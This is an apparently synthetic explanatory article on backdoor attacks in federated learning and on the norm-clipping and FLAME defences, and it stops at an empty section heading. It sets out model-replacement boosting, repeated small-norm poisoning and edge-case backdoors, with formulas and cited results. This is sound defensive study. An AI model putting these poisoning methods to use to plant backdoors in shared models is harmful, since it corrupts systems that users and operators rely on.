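# Norm clipping and FLAME: two defences against backdoors in federated learning, and where they fail

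## How a poisoned update enters a shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. For example, a keyboard app can improve its next-word suggestions by learning from what millions of people type on their phones, without anyone uploading their messages. A central server sends the current model to the phones, each phone trains it a little on its own data, and the server combines the results.

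The server cannot check how a phone arrived at its result, so an attacker can use a phone's contribution to tamper with the model. A backdoor is the hardest kind of tampering to notice because the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on chosen inputs and works normally on all others. Researchers have proposed many defences, including norm clipping, which caps the size of each contribution, and FLAME, which also discards contributions that point in an unusual direction and adds random noise.

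### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its basic rule, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Federated averaging is still the most widely used way of combining results, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), whose survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* covers more than 200 papers.

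In each round of training, the server picks a random group of clients (the devices or organisations that take part) and sends them the global model, the current version of the shared model. Each client trains it for a few passes over its own data and sends back the resulting update. The server averages these updates to produce a new global model for the next round. A realistic phone system might have ten million clients or more, of which perhaps 100 to 1,000 take part in any one round, according to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

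To a computer a model is a long list of numbers, its weights. Write $G$ for the global model at the start of the round and $W_i$ for the model that client $i$ has after training. The difference $u_i = W_i - G$ is the client's update. With $n$ clients in the round, all counting equally, the new global model is

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{n}\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n).$$

This is the same as averaging the trained models themselves. McMahan and colleagues gave more weight to clients with more training examples. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), who introduced FLAME, weighted all clients equally because the server cannot verify reported dataset sizes, and a client could otherwise gain far more influence by claiming an enormous dataset.

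Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useful network if both started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this on pairs of small networks that read handwritten digits. When the two networks had started from the same weights and trained on different data, their average did better on the full training set than either of them, but when they had started from different random weights, the average was bad. Clients in a federated round all start from the same weights, $G$, so their models meet this condition.

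Federated learning is meant to keep data on the client, but an update can still reveal some of it. A next-word model typically has weights that change only if a particular word occurs in the training text. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that someone who reads one client's update can therefore list the words its owner recently typed. Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum.

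Honest updates differ from one another, often by a lot, because client data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). One person's photos or messages, for example, are not a fair sample of everybody's. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list differences in labels, features and quantity of data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) argues that because federated learning is meant to benefit from unusual data, the server should accept updates that look strange, and an attacker can hide a poisoned update among them.

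### Backdoors and how researchers score them

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' running example is a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cars and birds. The attacker wants it to label green cars as birds and to classify everything else correctly, including cars of other colours. Any photograph of a green car triggers this backdoor, so nobody has to alter the image. Other backdoors respond to a mark that the attacker adds to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels.

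Two numbers measure the success of such an attack. Backdoor accuracy, which some papers call attack success rate, is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. The attacker wants high backdoor accuracy without lowering main-task accuracy. A defender tries to bring backdoor accuracy close to zero while losing little main-task accuracy.

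The backdoor accuracy figure rests on only three original images. The dataset had 30 images of green cars, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept three out of the attacker's training data, then tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. Main-task accuracy depends heavily on the task. A good next-word predictor is right only about one time in five, so 20% accuracy on that task is no sign of damage.

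A server with some test data can measure main-task accuracy but not backdoor accuracy, because it does not know which inputs the attacker has chosen. Sun and colleagues say this makes backdoors harder to detect than untargeted attacks, which aim to spoil the model in general and so lower its main-task accuracy.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training examples on a client, for example by relabelling its green cars as birds, and the client's normal training then produces a poisoned update. Model poisoning requires full control of the client, because the attacker also changes how the training runs or edits the update before sending it. In either case, the poisoned update the server receives is a vector of the same size and format as all the others.

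### Why boosting works

Averaging weakens an attack that relies on data poisoning alone. Let $d$ be the change that the attacker wants, so that the model $G + d$ contains the backdoor and otherwise performs as well as $G$. Suppose 30 clients take part in the round and the attacker controls one. If that client sends $d$, the server divides it by 30, so the global model receives only about 3% of the intended change. Honest training in later rounds tends to erase what remains.

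Boosting cancels the division. The attacker multiplies the update by $n$ before sending it, and the average becomes

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{n}\Big(n\,d + \sum_{\text{honest}} u_i\Big) = G + d + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}} u_i.$$

Boosting adds all of $d$ to the shared model. If the attacker wants to raise a single weight by 0.02, an unboosted update in a round of 30 clients raises it by less than 0.0007. A boosted update contains 0.6 in that position, so after the division by 30 the weight rises by exactly 0.02.

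The last term is the contribution of the 29 honest clients. Late in training, the global model is already good, so honest updates point in different directions and their sum is close to zero. The new global model is then almost exactly $G + d$, the attacker's own model, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues named the attack "model replacement". Earlier in training, the honest term is larger, so the attack still works but less well.

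The multiplier is $n$ only when the server weights all clients equally. If it weights them by dataset size, the multiplier is the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's own number, as Sun and colleagues derive. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's rule with a learning rate $\eta$ and divide by $N$, the number of clients in the entire system, so their multiplier is $N/\eta$. It was 100 in both of their tests. The word-prediction test had 100 clients in each round. The image test had only ten, but the server moved the model by a tenth of their average update, so the attacker needed another factor of ten. A smaller multiplier replaces the model only in part, but in their tests that was still enough for good backdoor accuracy.

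Several attackers in the same round can also split the scaling between them. If three of 30 clients are attackers, each needs to multiply its update by only ten, which makes the attack harder to detect for defences based on update size.

In the experiments, a single attacker taking part in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. Data poisoning under the same conditions failed to plant the backdoor at all. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let attackers return over 100 rounds, model replacement with control of 1% of the clients worked as well on the image task as data poisoning with control of 20%. The set-up favoured the attacker in one way, because no honest client had any pictures of green cars. When honest clients do have similar examples, the attack still succeeds, but the backdoor fades sooner.

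Most backdoors of this kind disappear unless the compromised clients keep taking part, according to a catalogue of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. But in tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, even a rather poor word-prediction backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single injection.

Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) accepts that it can be highly effective but considers it hard to carry out in deployed systems, because it requires a stronger attacker who strikes when the model has nearly converged. The paper considers it more realistic that a group of malicious clients would submit backdoored updates over several rounds. On timing, Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that deployed models keep learning from their users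 after they converge, which gives an attacker repeated chances. That seems right for a phone keyboard, but it is less persuasive for a model that a few hospitals train once and then freeze, where the multi-round attack would be the greater worry.

### What the server can measure

When secure aggregation is off, the server can see individual updates. It can treat each one as an arrow from the old global model to the client's new one and measure its length and direction, but it cannot tell from the numbers what the update is for.

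Length is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|u\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_p^2},$$

where $u_1$ to $u_p$ are now the entries of a single update, one for each of the model's $p$ weights. To compare the directions of two updates $u$ and $v$, the server can use cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$c(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

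Here $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Both quantities are easy to check by hand in a model with two weights. Suppose an honest client sends the update (3, 4), whose norm is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. The table compares this update with four others.

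| Update | l2 norm | Cosine distance from (3, 4) | What it might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.04 | another honest client |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 1 | poisoned, odd in direction |
| (90, 120) | 150 | 0 | poisoned, boosted 30 times |
| (3.2, 3.6) | 4.8 | 0.003 | poisoned, close to honest ones |

The update (4, −3) has an ordinary length, and only its angle is unusual. The update (90, 120) can be detected only by its length, because multiplying a vector by 30 doesn't change its direction. Cosine distance therefore doesn't register boosting by any factor. The same formulas apply to real models. The photograph classifier in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments has 2.7 million weights, so each update to it is a vector with 2.7 million entries.

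Nguyen and colleagues sort poisoned updates into three kinds. The first kind points in an unusual direction. These updates tend to come from clients that have trained hard on the backdoor, with a large share of poisoned examples or many passes over them, which pulls the weights away from where honest training would take them. The second kind is too long, and model replacement is the standard example. The third kind is close to honest updates in both length and direction, because the attacker has restrained the training or scaled the result down. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already shown that a poisoned update need not look like an outlier. In their constrain-and-scale method, the attacker's training penalises any departure from what the server treats as normal.

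An attacker with full control of a client chooses both the length and the angle of its update, so a single update can be both too long and at an unusual angle. Honest clients can also send unusual updates. Someone who photographs only boats may well send an update at a wide angle to everyone else's, and if the server rejects it, the shared model learns nothing from that person's data.

Norm clipping limits only an update's length, so it removes the advantage of boosting but leaves (4, −3) unchanged. FLAME's filter on direction is meant to remove updates like (4, −3). The update (3.2, 3.6) is shorter than the honest ones and points almost the same way, so neither a limit on length nor a filter on direction would catch it. FLAME relies on added noise to cancel the backdoor in such updates.

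## Norm clipping: the rule and what it guarantees

Norm clipping sets a greatest permitted length for every update, the clipping bound $M$. Before averaging, the server multiplies each update $u_i$ by the smaller of 1 and $M/\|u_i\|$, so the new global model is

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\|u_i\|}\right) u_i.$$

The server leaves an update unchanged if its l2 norm is at most $M$. If the norm is larger, the server scales the update down to norm $M$ without changing its direction. In the two-weight example, the boosted update (90, 120) has norm 150. With $M = 5$, the server multiplies it by 1/30, which exactly cancels the thirtyfold boost and gives (3, 4).

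A server could also discard updates longer than $M$ instead of clipping them. Sun and colleagues started from that simpler rule, then assumed an attacker who knows $M$ and so never sends a longer update. Discarding never removes this attacker's update and clipping never shortens it, so the two defences are equivalent in the sense that the server averages in the same poisoned update under either.

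Discarding and clipping differ when an attacker doesn't know $M$ and boosts its update too far. Discarding removes the whole update, while clipping shortens it to length $M$ and still includes it. Clipping also keeps more of the long update from an honest client with unusual data, since the update keeps its direction and loses only some of its length.

It is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the bound. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trains the models in its phone keyboard, Gboard. The phones clip their own updates, so the server has to send them the bound.

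### How far attackers can move the model

Suppose $k$ of the $n$ clients in a round are attackers. Each of their clipped updates has length at most $M$, and the length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths. Their joint contribution to the new global model therefore satisfies

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{attackers}} \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\|u_j\|}\right) u_j\right\| \le \frac{1}{n}\,(\underbrace{M + \dots + M}_{k}) = \frac{kM}{n}.$$

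The attackers reach this limit if they all send updates of length $M$ in the same direction. The limit applies to the distance between the new model and the one the server would have produced if the attackers had sent only zeros. The distance from the model that honest updates would have produced can be up to $2kM/n$, because an honest update of length $M$ might have pointed the opposite way.

If the server multiplies the average by a learning rate $\eta$, the limit becomes $\eta kM/n$. If it weights clients by dataset size, the attackers' share of the total weight replaces $k/n$.

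The derivation does not assume an honest majority, so the model moves by at most $M$ even if every client in the round is an attacker. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) reports tests in which attackers outnumbered honest clients in some rounds. In those tests, training converged with a form of clipping but not without it.

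Suppose a round has 30 clients and a bound of 3, and one attacker wants to change the model by a vector of length 2. The attacker boosts this change by 30, which gives an update of norm 60. Without clipping, the model moves by 60/30 = 2. With clipping, the server multiplies the update by 3/60 = 0.05, which reduces its norm to 3, and the model moves by 3/30 = 0.1. Without boosting, the attacker would have moved the model by 2/30, or about 0.067. Boosting therefore increases the attacker's effect by a factor of 1.5 with clipping, compared with 30 without it.

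The guarantee does not restrict the direction of the movement, so the attacker can use all of the 0.1 for the backdoor. Late in training, when honest updates largely cancel one another, 0.1 in a steady direction may be a large part of the model's change in a round. Two models with similar weights can also behave differently on some inputs. *RoFL* (2021) found that norm bounds stop a single client from replacing the model but have limited effect on attacks that exploit the model's memorisation. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) raises a similar concern about inputs that are underrepresented in the training data.

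The limit also applies to each round separately. One attacker who takes part in every round can contribute 0.1 each time, which adds up to 2 after 20 rounds and 10 after 100. Honest clients may undo some of this by retraining from the altered model each round, but the clipping rule doesn't guarantee it.

The attackers' share of all clients matters more than how many of them the server happens to pick in any single round. If they control a fraction $\epsilon$ of clients and the server picks clients at random, $k/n$ averages $\epsilon$, so their average push per round is at most $\epsilon M$. With 1% of clients and $M = 3$, that limit is 0.03. Some attackers design backdoors to work within this limit.

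### The 2019 test on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping on EMNIST, a collection of digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with roughly 100 images per person. Each person was one client, so the data were naturally non-IID. In each round, each of 30 clients trained a small five-layer network for five passes over its own digits.

The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens by chosen writers as ones, and the main set-up used 30 such writers, or around 300 images. Unlike in the green-car tests, honest clients' training worked against the backdoor, because they could hold correctly labelled sevens by the same writers.

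To compare bounds, Sun and colleagues put one attacker in every round and told it $M$. The attacker trained its backdoored model to stay within $M/30$ of the global model, then multiplied the difference by 30, so the norm of its update never exceeded $M$. The experiment therefore measured how much of a backdoor an attacker can insert while staying within the bound.

The experiments used bounds of 3, 5 and 10. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even a bound of 3 left nearly all honest updates unchanged. That bound, 1.5 times the length of a long honest update, stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5, or 2.5 times that length, did not stop it.

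The attack also weakened when attackers controlled less than 1% of clients, and it weakened as the number of chosen writers grew, because the model then had to learn more exceptions.

The paper's clipping formula adds up the clipped updates without dividing by $n$. Taken literally, it would let one attacker move the model by $M$ in a round rather than by $M/30$. This is almost certainly a slip, because Sun and colleagues convert their bounds of 3, 5 and 10 into 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 before boosting, which makes sense only if the server divides by 30.

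Sun and colleagues also tried combining clipping with a little random noise, an idea from differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals very little about whether any one person's data went into it, and it normally requires a lot of noise. Sun and colleagues wanted only to disturb the backdoor, so they used much less. A bound of 5 had failed on its own, but adding Gaussian noise to each weight reduced the backdoor's success further without much harm to the main task.

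It is unclear how much noise Sun and colleagues added, because their text gives 0.025 as the variance but the label on their figure gives it as $\sigma$, the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.16, six times as much. With a bound of 5, one attacker can push the model by 5/30, or about 0.17, in a round. If the server adds the noise once, to the average, then the noise along the attacker's direction has standard deviation $\sigma$. That would be about a seventh of the attacker's push if 0.025 is the standard deviation, and nearly equal to the push if 0.025 is the variance. The smaller value fits better with their description of the noise as small, but it would be safer to try both when reusing the setting.

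The result is encouraging for a rule that needs little computation, but it comes from one easy task and one way of attacking. Sun and colleagues noted that an attacker might do better by searching directly for the most harmful update within the bound, or by planning over several rounds. They also gave no method for choosing $M$.

### Choosing a fixed bound

A bound that works for one model can be useless for another. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) reports norms from 0.22 to 135 for honest updates on six standard tasks. An update's norm depends on the model, the loss function, the amount of data on each device and the client's learning rate. On a handwritten-character task, most norms lay between 0.28 and 0.85, so a bound of 3 would have let an attacker send an update more than three times as long as a long honest one. On one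 of the tasks built from Stack Overflow data, most lay between 16 and 135, and the same bound would have cut almost every honest update to a small fraction of its length.

If $M$ is too high, the attackers' allowance $kM/n$ grows with it and the defence gives little protection. If $M$ is too low, honest clients lose most of their influence and the model learns slowly or not at all. A low bound also changes what the model learns. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is already at the best compromise between its ten clients, all of them honest. Eight would lower it by 1 and two would raise it by 4, so the updates cancel. With $M = 1$, the two large updates shrink to 1 each, and the average becomes $(-8 + 2)/10 = -0.6$. This moves the model away from the compromise and towards what the majority prefers.

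*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) reports both problems in a network without a server, where each of 60 participants averages its neighbours' updates. With a bound of 0.05, the model did not converge. A bound of 0.25 cut backdoor accuracy from 100% to 40% but also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Bounds of 0.5 and 1 reduced main-task accuracy less, but backdoor accuracy rose back towards its level without a defence.

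Sun and colleagues found a bound that worked, but Syros and colleagues did not, perhaps partly because the groups in their peer-to-peer network were smaller. Each participant had about 12 neighbours, so a single malicious neighbour could shift that participant's model by about $M/13$ per round, compared with $M/30$ in the EMNIST test. The attackers also controlled 10% of the network and occupied well-connected positions in it.

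Syros and colleagues solved the problem with two bounds, 0.1 for updates from neighbours and 1 for the participant's own. After 200 rounds the backdoor had failed completely and main-task accuracy was 96%. This solution requires each participant to have an update of its own that it can trust, which a central server normally lacks.

Raising the server's learning rate can make up for a low bound, and Andrew and colleagues retuned it for this reason. But the learning rate also multiplies the attackers' contribution. Halving $M$ and doubling $\eta$ leaves $\eta kM/n$ unchanged, so a low bound protects less than it seems to if the server compensates this way.

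### Bounds that follow the updates

Since norms differ between tasks and change during training, a server can let the bound follow them. Andrew and colleagues' method aims at a chosen quantile $\gamma$ of the update lengths, for example the median, $\gamma = 0.5$. Each client reports whether its update was within the current bound $C$. The server works out the share $b$ that were, adds noise to protect privacy, and sets

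$$C_{\text{new}} = C \cdot \exp\big(-0.2\,(b - \gamma)\big).$$

The bound falls if too many updates are within it and rises if too few are. When the target is the median update norm, a bound that starts far too low grows tenfold in about 25 rounds.

On five of the six tasks, clipping to the median did about as well as the best fixed bound Andrew and colleagues found afterwards. On the sixth, the Stack Overflow task with very long updates, the fixed bound scored 56.1% and the median 51.5%.

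Adaptive clipping, which sets the bound at a target quantile of update lengths, was designed for privacy and tested without attackers. Attackers could push the bound up by all reporting that their updates exceed it. With $k$ attackers among $n$ clients and a target quantile $\gamma$, the bound settles where the share of honest updates within it equals $\gamma/(1 - k/n)$. If the target is the median and three of 30 clients are attackers, the bound settles at the 56th percentile of honest lengths instead of the 50th, a small change. With a target of 0.9, the same three attackers would push it up to the longest honest update, and a fourth would make it rise indefinitely. The median is therefore a much safer target than a high quantile, although it shortens about half of the honest updates in every round.

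Xu and colleagues found that, for Google's Gboard, a fixed bound gave models equal to or slightly better than those trained with an adaptive bound, and was more reliable with many clients per round. With an adaptive bound, their German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They still found the adaptive method useful for choosing a fixed bound. For British English, with at least 6,500 phones in each round, they watched the estimated median level off and then fixed the bound at 5.

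Some defences recalculate the bound from each round's updates. FLAME uses the median norm, as does *SABRE-FL* (2025) when it tests norm clipping as a rival defence. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) shrinks any update whose norm exceeds one bound to a second, smaller bound, the minimum norm in that round. Using the minimum seems risky because a single client with a tiny update can set it unless an earlier filter removes that client.

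Recent theory gives reason to be careful with any constant setting. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that clipping at a fixed quantile can leave an error that remains however long training runs, and that changing the quantile over time can control this error. The ten-client example has this problem because the median length there is 1, so clipping to the median pushes the model off the compromise just as the fixed bound did.

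The other reason comes from Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*. They study servers that clip the clients' vectors and then combine them with a robust rule, such as a trimmed mean, in place of the plain average. In their definition, a rule $F$ that tolerates $f$ attackers is robust if there is a constant $\kappa$ such that, for every set $S$ of $n - f$ vectors with average $\bar{x}_S$,

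$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2.$$

The result's distance from the honest average must be at most proportional to how much honest clients disagree. Allouah and colleagues prove that clipping updates to any fixed bound before applying a robust rule destroys this property. For example, suppose all 30 clients send (6, 8), which has length 10, and the bound is 5. The clients agree exactly, so the permitted error is zero. But clipping shrinks every update to (3, 4), so the rule returns (3, 4), which is 5 away from the honest average.

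The $kM/n$ guarantee still holds, because a fixed bound limits what attackers contribute. But the bound can also shrink the updates of honest clients who all agree, and no value of $M$ avoids this in every round.

Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping, shortens the $\lfloor 2(f/n)(n-f) \rfloor$ longest vectors to the length of the next longest. With 30 clients and up to three attackers, the formula gives 5.4, so the server cuts the five longest vectors to the length of the sixth. At most three of those six can come from attackers, so at least three are honest. The clipped length therefore never exceeds the original length of some honest vector, which limits each attacker's influence. Allouah and colleagues prove that this clipping keeps the aggregation rule robust and at most triples $\kappa$.

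One experiment compared fixed and adaptive bounds on handwritten digits with 15 clients, three or four of them attackers. None of the fixed bounds tested (0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20) did well in every setting. A bound of 2 did best of these when client data differed strongly and there were three attackers, but with a fourth attacker its worst-case accuracy fell below 50%. When the digits were sorted by label before being shared out, so that each honest client had hardly any variety of digits, the bound of 2 reached only 25% in the worst case against three attackers, while the adaptive bound reached 75%.

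These attacks targeted main-task accuracy, and the server used robust rules throughout. The results therefore show that adaptive bounds protect main-task accuracy under those conditions, but not how well they stop backdoors. The adaptive bound shrank steadily as training converged, whereas a fixed bound generous enough for the early rounds would have become looser relative to honest updates. This tightening gives the adaptive bound a clear advantage against backdoors, because model replacement works best late in training.

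### Other methods called clipping

Private training often uses a different kind of clipping. For each training example, a client computes a gradient, which determines how that example changes the weights. In per-example clipping, as *Adap DP-FL* (2022) defines it, the client scales down any gradient longer than a threshold. This limits how much one photograph or message can affect training. It puts no fixed limit on the client's whole update, because many short steps can add up to a long one. An attacker with full control of the client can also skip the clipping.

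Privacy researchers have also clipped whole updates. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) did so to hide everything one user contributed, with either one bound for the entire update or a separate bound for each layer of the network. Separate bounds can change an update's direction, since each layer may shrink by a different factor. In the standard private algorithm, as *DP-LAC* (2026) describes it, the server sums the clipped updates and adds noise in proportion to the bound, so a lower bound also means less noise.

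The formula is the same as in norm clipping, but a defence against backdoors can't rely on clients to apply it. An honest phone that clips its own update protects its owner's privacy, while a malicious phone would skip the step. The server therefore has to clip updates itself or check that clients have done so, which is harder when secure aggregation hides individual updates.

A third method, *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), clips the global model itself. The server averages the clients' updates without clipping them, then scales down the resulting model if its weights, taken as one vector, are longer than a bound. It then adds noise. This doesn't limit any single client's update. If the global model has length 15 and the bound is 20, a boosted update can move the model by 5 without triggering any clipping.

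CRFL protects the model by combining clipping with noise. After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and returns their most common prediction. Xie and colleagues can then certify, for a particular input, that the prediction would have been the same without the attack, provided that the attackers' changes to their training data were small enough. The certificate covers predictions, which $kM/n$ does not, but it assumes that each attacker attacks only once and that all attack in the same round.

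## Backdoors that work within the norm limit

Clipping relies on harmful updates having large norms, as they do in model replacement, where the attacker boosts the update. But an attacker can also spread the change over many rounds, or choose a backdoor that needs only a small change. Updates with small norms may then be enough, depending on how much the attackers add in each round and how much of it honest training removes.

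### Small pushes that add up

In the earlier example, one attacker's pushes of 0.1 per round added up to 2, the change it wanted, after 20 rounds and to 10 after 100. That assumes honest training undoes none of the change, but it usually undoes some. Suppose the attacker adds $a$ in each round and honest clients remove a fixed share $f$ of whatever has built up. Starting from zero, the size of the change after $t$ rounds is

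$$B_t = (1-f)\,B_{t-1} + a = \frac{a}{f}\Big(1-(1-f)^t\Big),$$

which levels off at $a/f$. With $a = 0.1$ and $f$ = 10%, the change never exceeds 1, half of what the attacker wants. With $f$ = 5% it levels off at 2, and with $f$ = 1% it passes 2 after 23 rounds and keeps growing towards 10. Real training is less regular than this, but the formula separates the two quantities that matter. Clipping limits $a$ and does nothing to raise $f$.

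*BAGEL* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared one-shot and repeated attacks under the same defence. The clients jointly trained an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of features that other people can use to build classifiers. Each attack round had ten clients, three of them malicious. In the one-shot version, the attackers boosted their updates by a factor of 100 and attacked once every 100 rounds. In the repeated version, they took part round after round without boosting.

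When the server clipped long updates and added Gaussian noise, the one-shot attack performed poorly, but the repeated attack still reached high backdoor accuracy. Without a defence, the repeated attack scored between 75% and 96% on classifiers for three image collections, compared with 11% to 36% for an unattacked encoder. Huang and colleagues don't state their clipping threshold, so it is hard to know whether a tighter bound would have stopped the repeated attack too. The experiment also used a large share of attackers, three in every ten clients.

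In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind FLAME) measured how effective poisoned updates are when an attacker repeats them without boosting. They used four image collections: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, the server did not clip updates, and the attacks started after the model had converged. A single unboosted poisoned update gave an average backdoor accuracy below 3% on every collection. When one attacker sent unboosted updates for 200 rounds, the averages ranged from 86% to 99%.

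They then tested clipping against eight attackers working independently. Each attacker had its own small pixel pattern and its own target class, and none boosted its updates. All eight took part in every round, so they filled eight of the ten places in each. The table shows the average backdoor accuracy across the eight patterns.

| Image collection | No defence | Clipping with a bound of 5 |
|---|---|---|
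| Fashion-MNIST | 84.78% | 84.80% |
| MNIST | 84.75% | 84.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.75% | 79.14% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The Fashion-MNIST and MNIST results are so similar with and without clipping that the bound probably shortened very few updates. The paper gives no update lengths to confirm this. A tighter bound might have worked, as it did for Sun and colleagues. Even so, the test shows that an attacker doesn't need an unusually long update if it can take part repeatedly.

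The attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet even without clipping, so clipping does not explain the low success rates there. The eight attackers seem to have interfered with one another. In tests there without any defence, one attacker reached a success rate of 93.55%, two averaged 87.79% and three averaged 32.11%.

The paper's main text gives a server learning rate of 0.01, but its appendix gives 0.1, which fits the boosting factor of 100 in its one-shot tests. At a rate of 0.1, each attacker could move the model by at most $0.1 \times 5/10 = 0.05$ per round. That limit is half the one in the earlier example, but over 200 rounds it again adds up to 10.

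The same study shows that backdoors do not always fade steadily. After one boosted attack, backdoor accuracy fell towards zero within 100 rounds on three of the collections. On CIFAR-10 it started to rise again after 20 rounds and reached nearly 70% by round 100, although the attacker had stopped. A fixed $f$ can't describe this rise, so the formula is best used for rough comparisons.

### Inputs that honest clients rarely hold

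In the EMNIST test by Sun and colleagues, honest clients' data could correct the backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) removed this correction by choosing inputs that honest clients hardly ever have, and called the result an edge-case backdoor. Formally, every input in the attacker's set has probability at most $p$ under the distribution of the training data, for some small $p > 0$.

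They built such backdoors for five tasks, in simulated systems with between 200 and 80,000 clients. One made a photograph classifier label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. Another made a digit classifier read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. A third made a model that judges the mood of tweets treat praise for the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

Backdoors that target rare inputs can also require a smaller change to the weights. For example, suppose a network layer has two weights and a single output, the sum of the inputs times their weights. Ordinary inputs reach this layer as (1, 0). The attacker wants to raise the output for a rare input by 0.4 without changing it for ordinary ones, so it can alter only the second weight. If the rare input reaches the layer as (0.6, 0.8), the second weight must rise by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If it reaches the layer as (0.98,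 0.2), much closer to an ordinary input, the weight must rise by 0.4/0.2 = 2, which is four times as much.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for one layer $l$ of a network. Their argument starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model answer wrongly. If alterations of size at most $\varepsilon$ are enough to get the attacker's answer on every backdoor input, then there is a set of backdoored weights $W'_l$ with

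$$\|W_l - W'_l\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of backdoor inputs, and $\rho$ measures how distinct the inputs are when they reach the layer. It is close to zero if one input is nearly a combination of the others. A small change is therefore enough when the model is easy to fool, the attacker targets few inputs and those inputs look unlike the rest. The paper concludes that nobody can rule out backdoors in general, because there is no known general method for eliminating adversarial examples.

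The theorem weakens the premise that harmful updates must have large norms, but it doesn't show that any particular clipping bound will fail. It requires that no input's representation at that layer is an exact combination of the others, which is hard to satisfy with a large dataset. It shows only that suitable weights exist, so an attacker still has to find them by training and then move the shared model there in steps of at most $M/n$.

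In the experiments with defences, one attacker took part in every tenth round. Attackers who controlled their own training and kept their updates within a norm limit got past clipping and the four other defences tested, one of which was adding noise. Larger amounts of noise suppressed the backdoor but also lowered main-task accuracy, and the model became particularly bad at recognising Southwest aeroplanes as aeroplanes.

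Clipping also failed against attackers who changed only their training data. Their updates tended to be long because nothing in their training limited the length. The backdoor took hold even though the server shortened the right updates, which makes this a particularly serious failure for clipping. Wang and colleagues suggest that each shortened update added part of the backdoor.

To check that the attack succeeded because corrections were missing, they gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share grew, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of the examples. Attacking less often, even in one round in 100, delayed the backdoor but did not prevent it if training went on long enough. The formula gives the same result when $f$ is close to zero, since a smaller $a$ then only delays the backdoor.

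The correction is unusually weak in this set-up because the original datasets contain none of the attacker's examples. CIFAR-10 has no photographs of Southwest aeroplanes, but a real system with millions of users would probably include some people who photograph them. An attacker in such a system must therefore find inputs that are rare enough to escape correction but common enough to be worth attacking. Wang and colleagues accept that these backdoors would seldom affect many people. They are more concerned that a model could consistently fail small groups, such as people with an uncommon style of handwriting, while its overall accuracy stayed high.

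### Weights that honest training seldom changes

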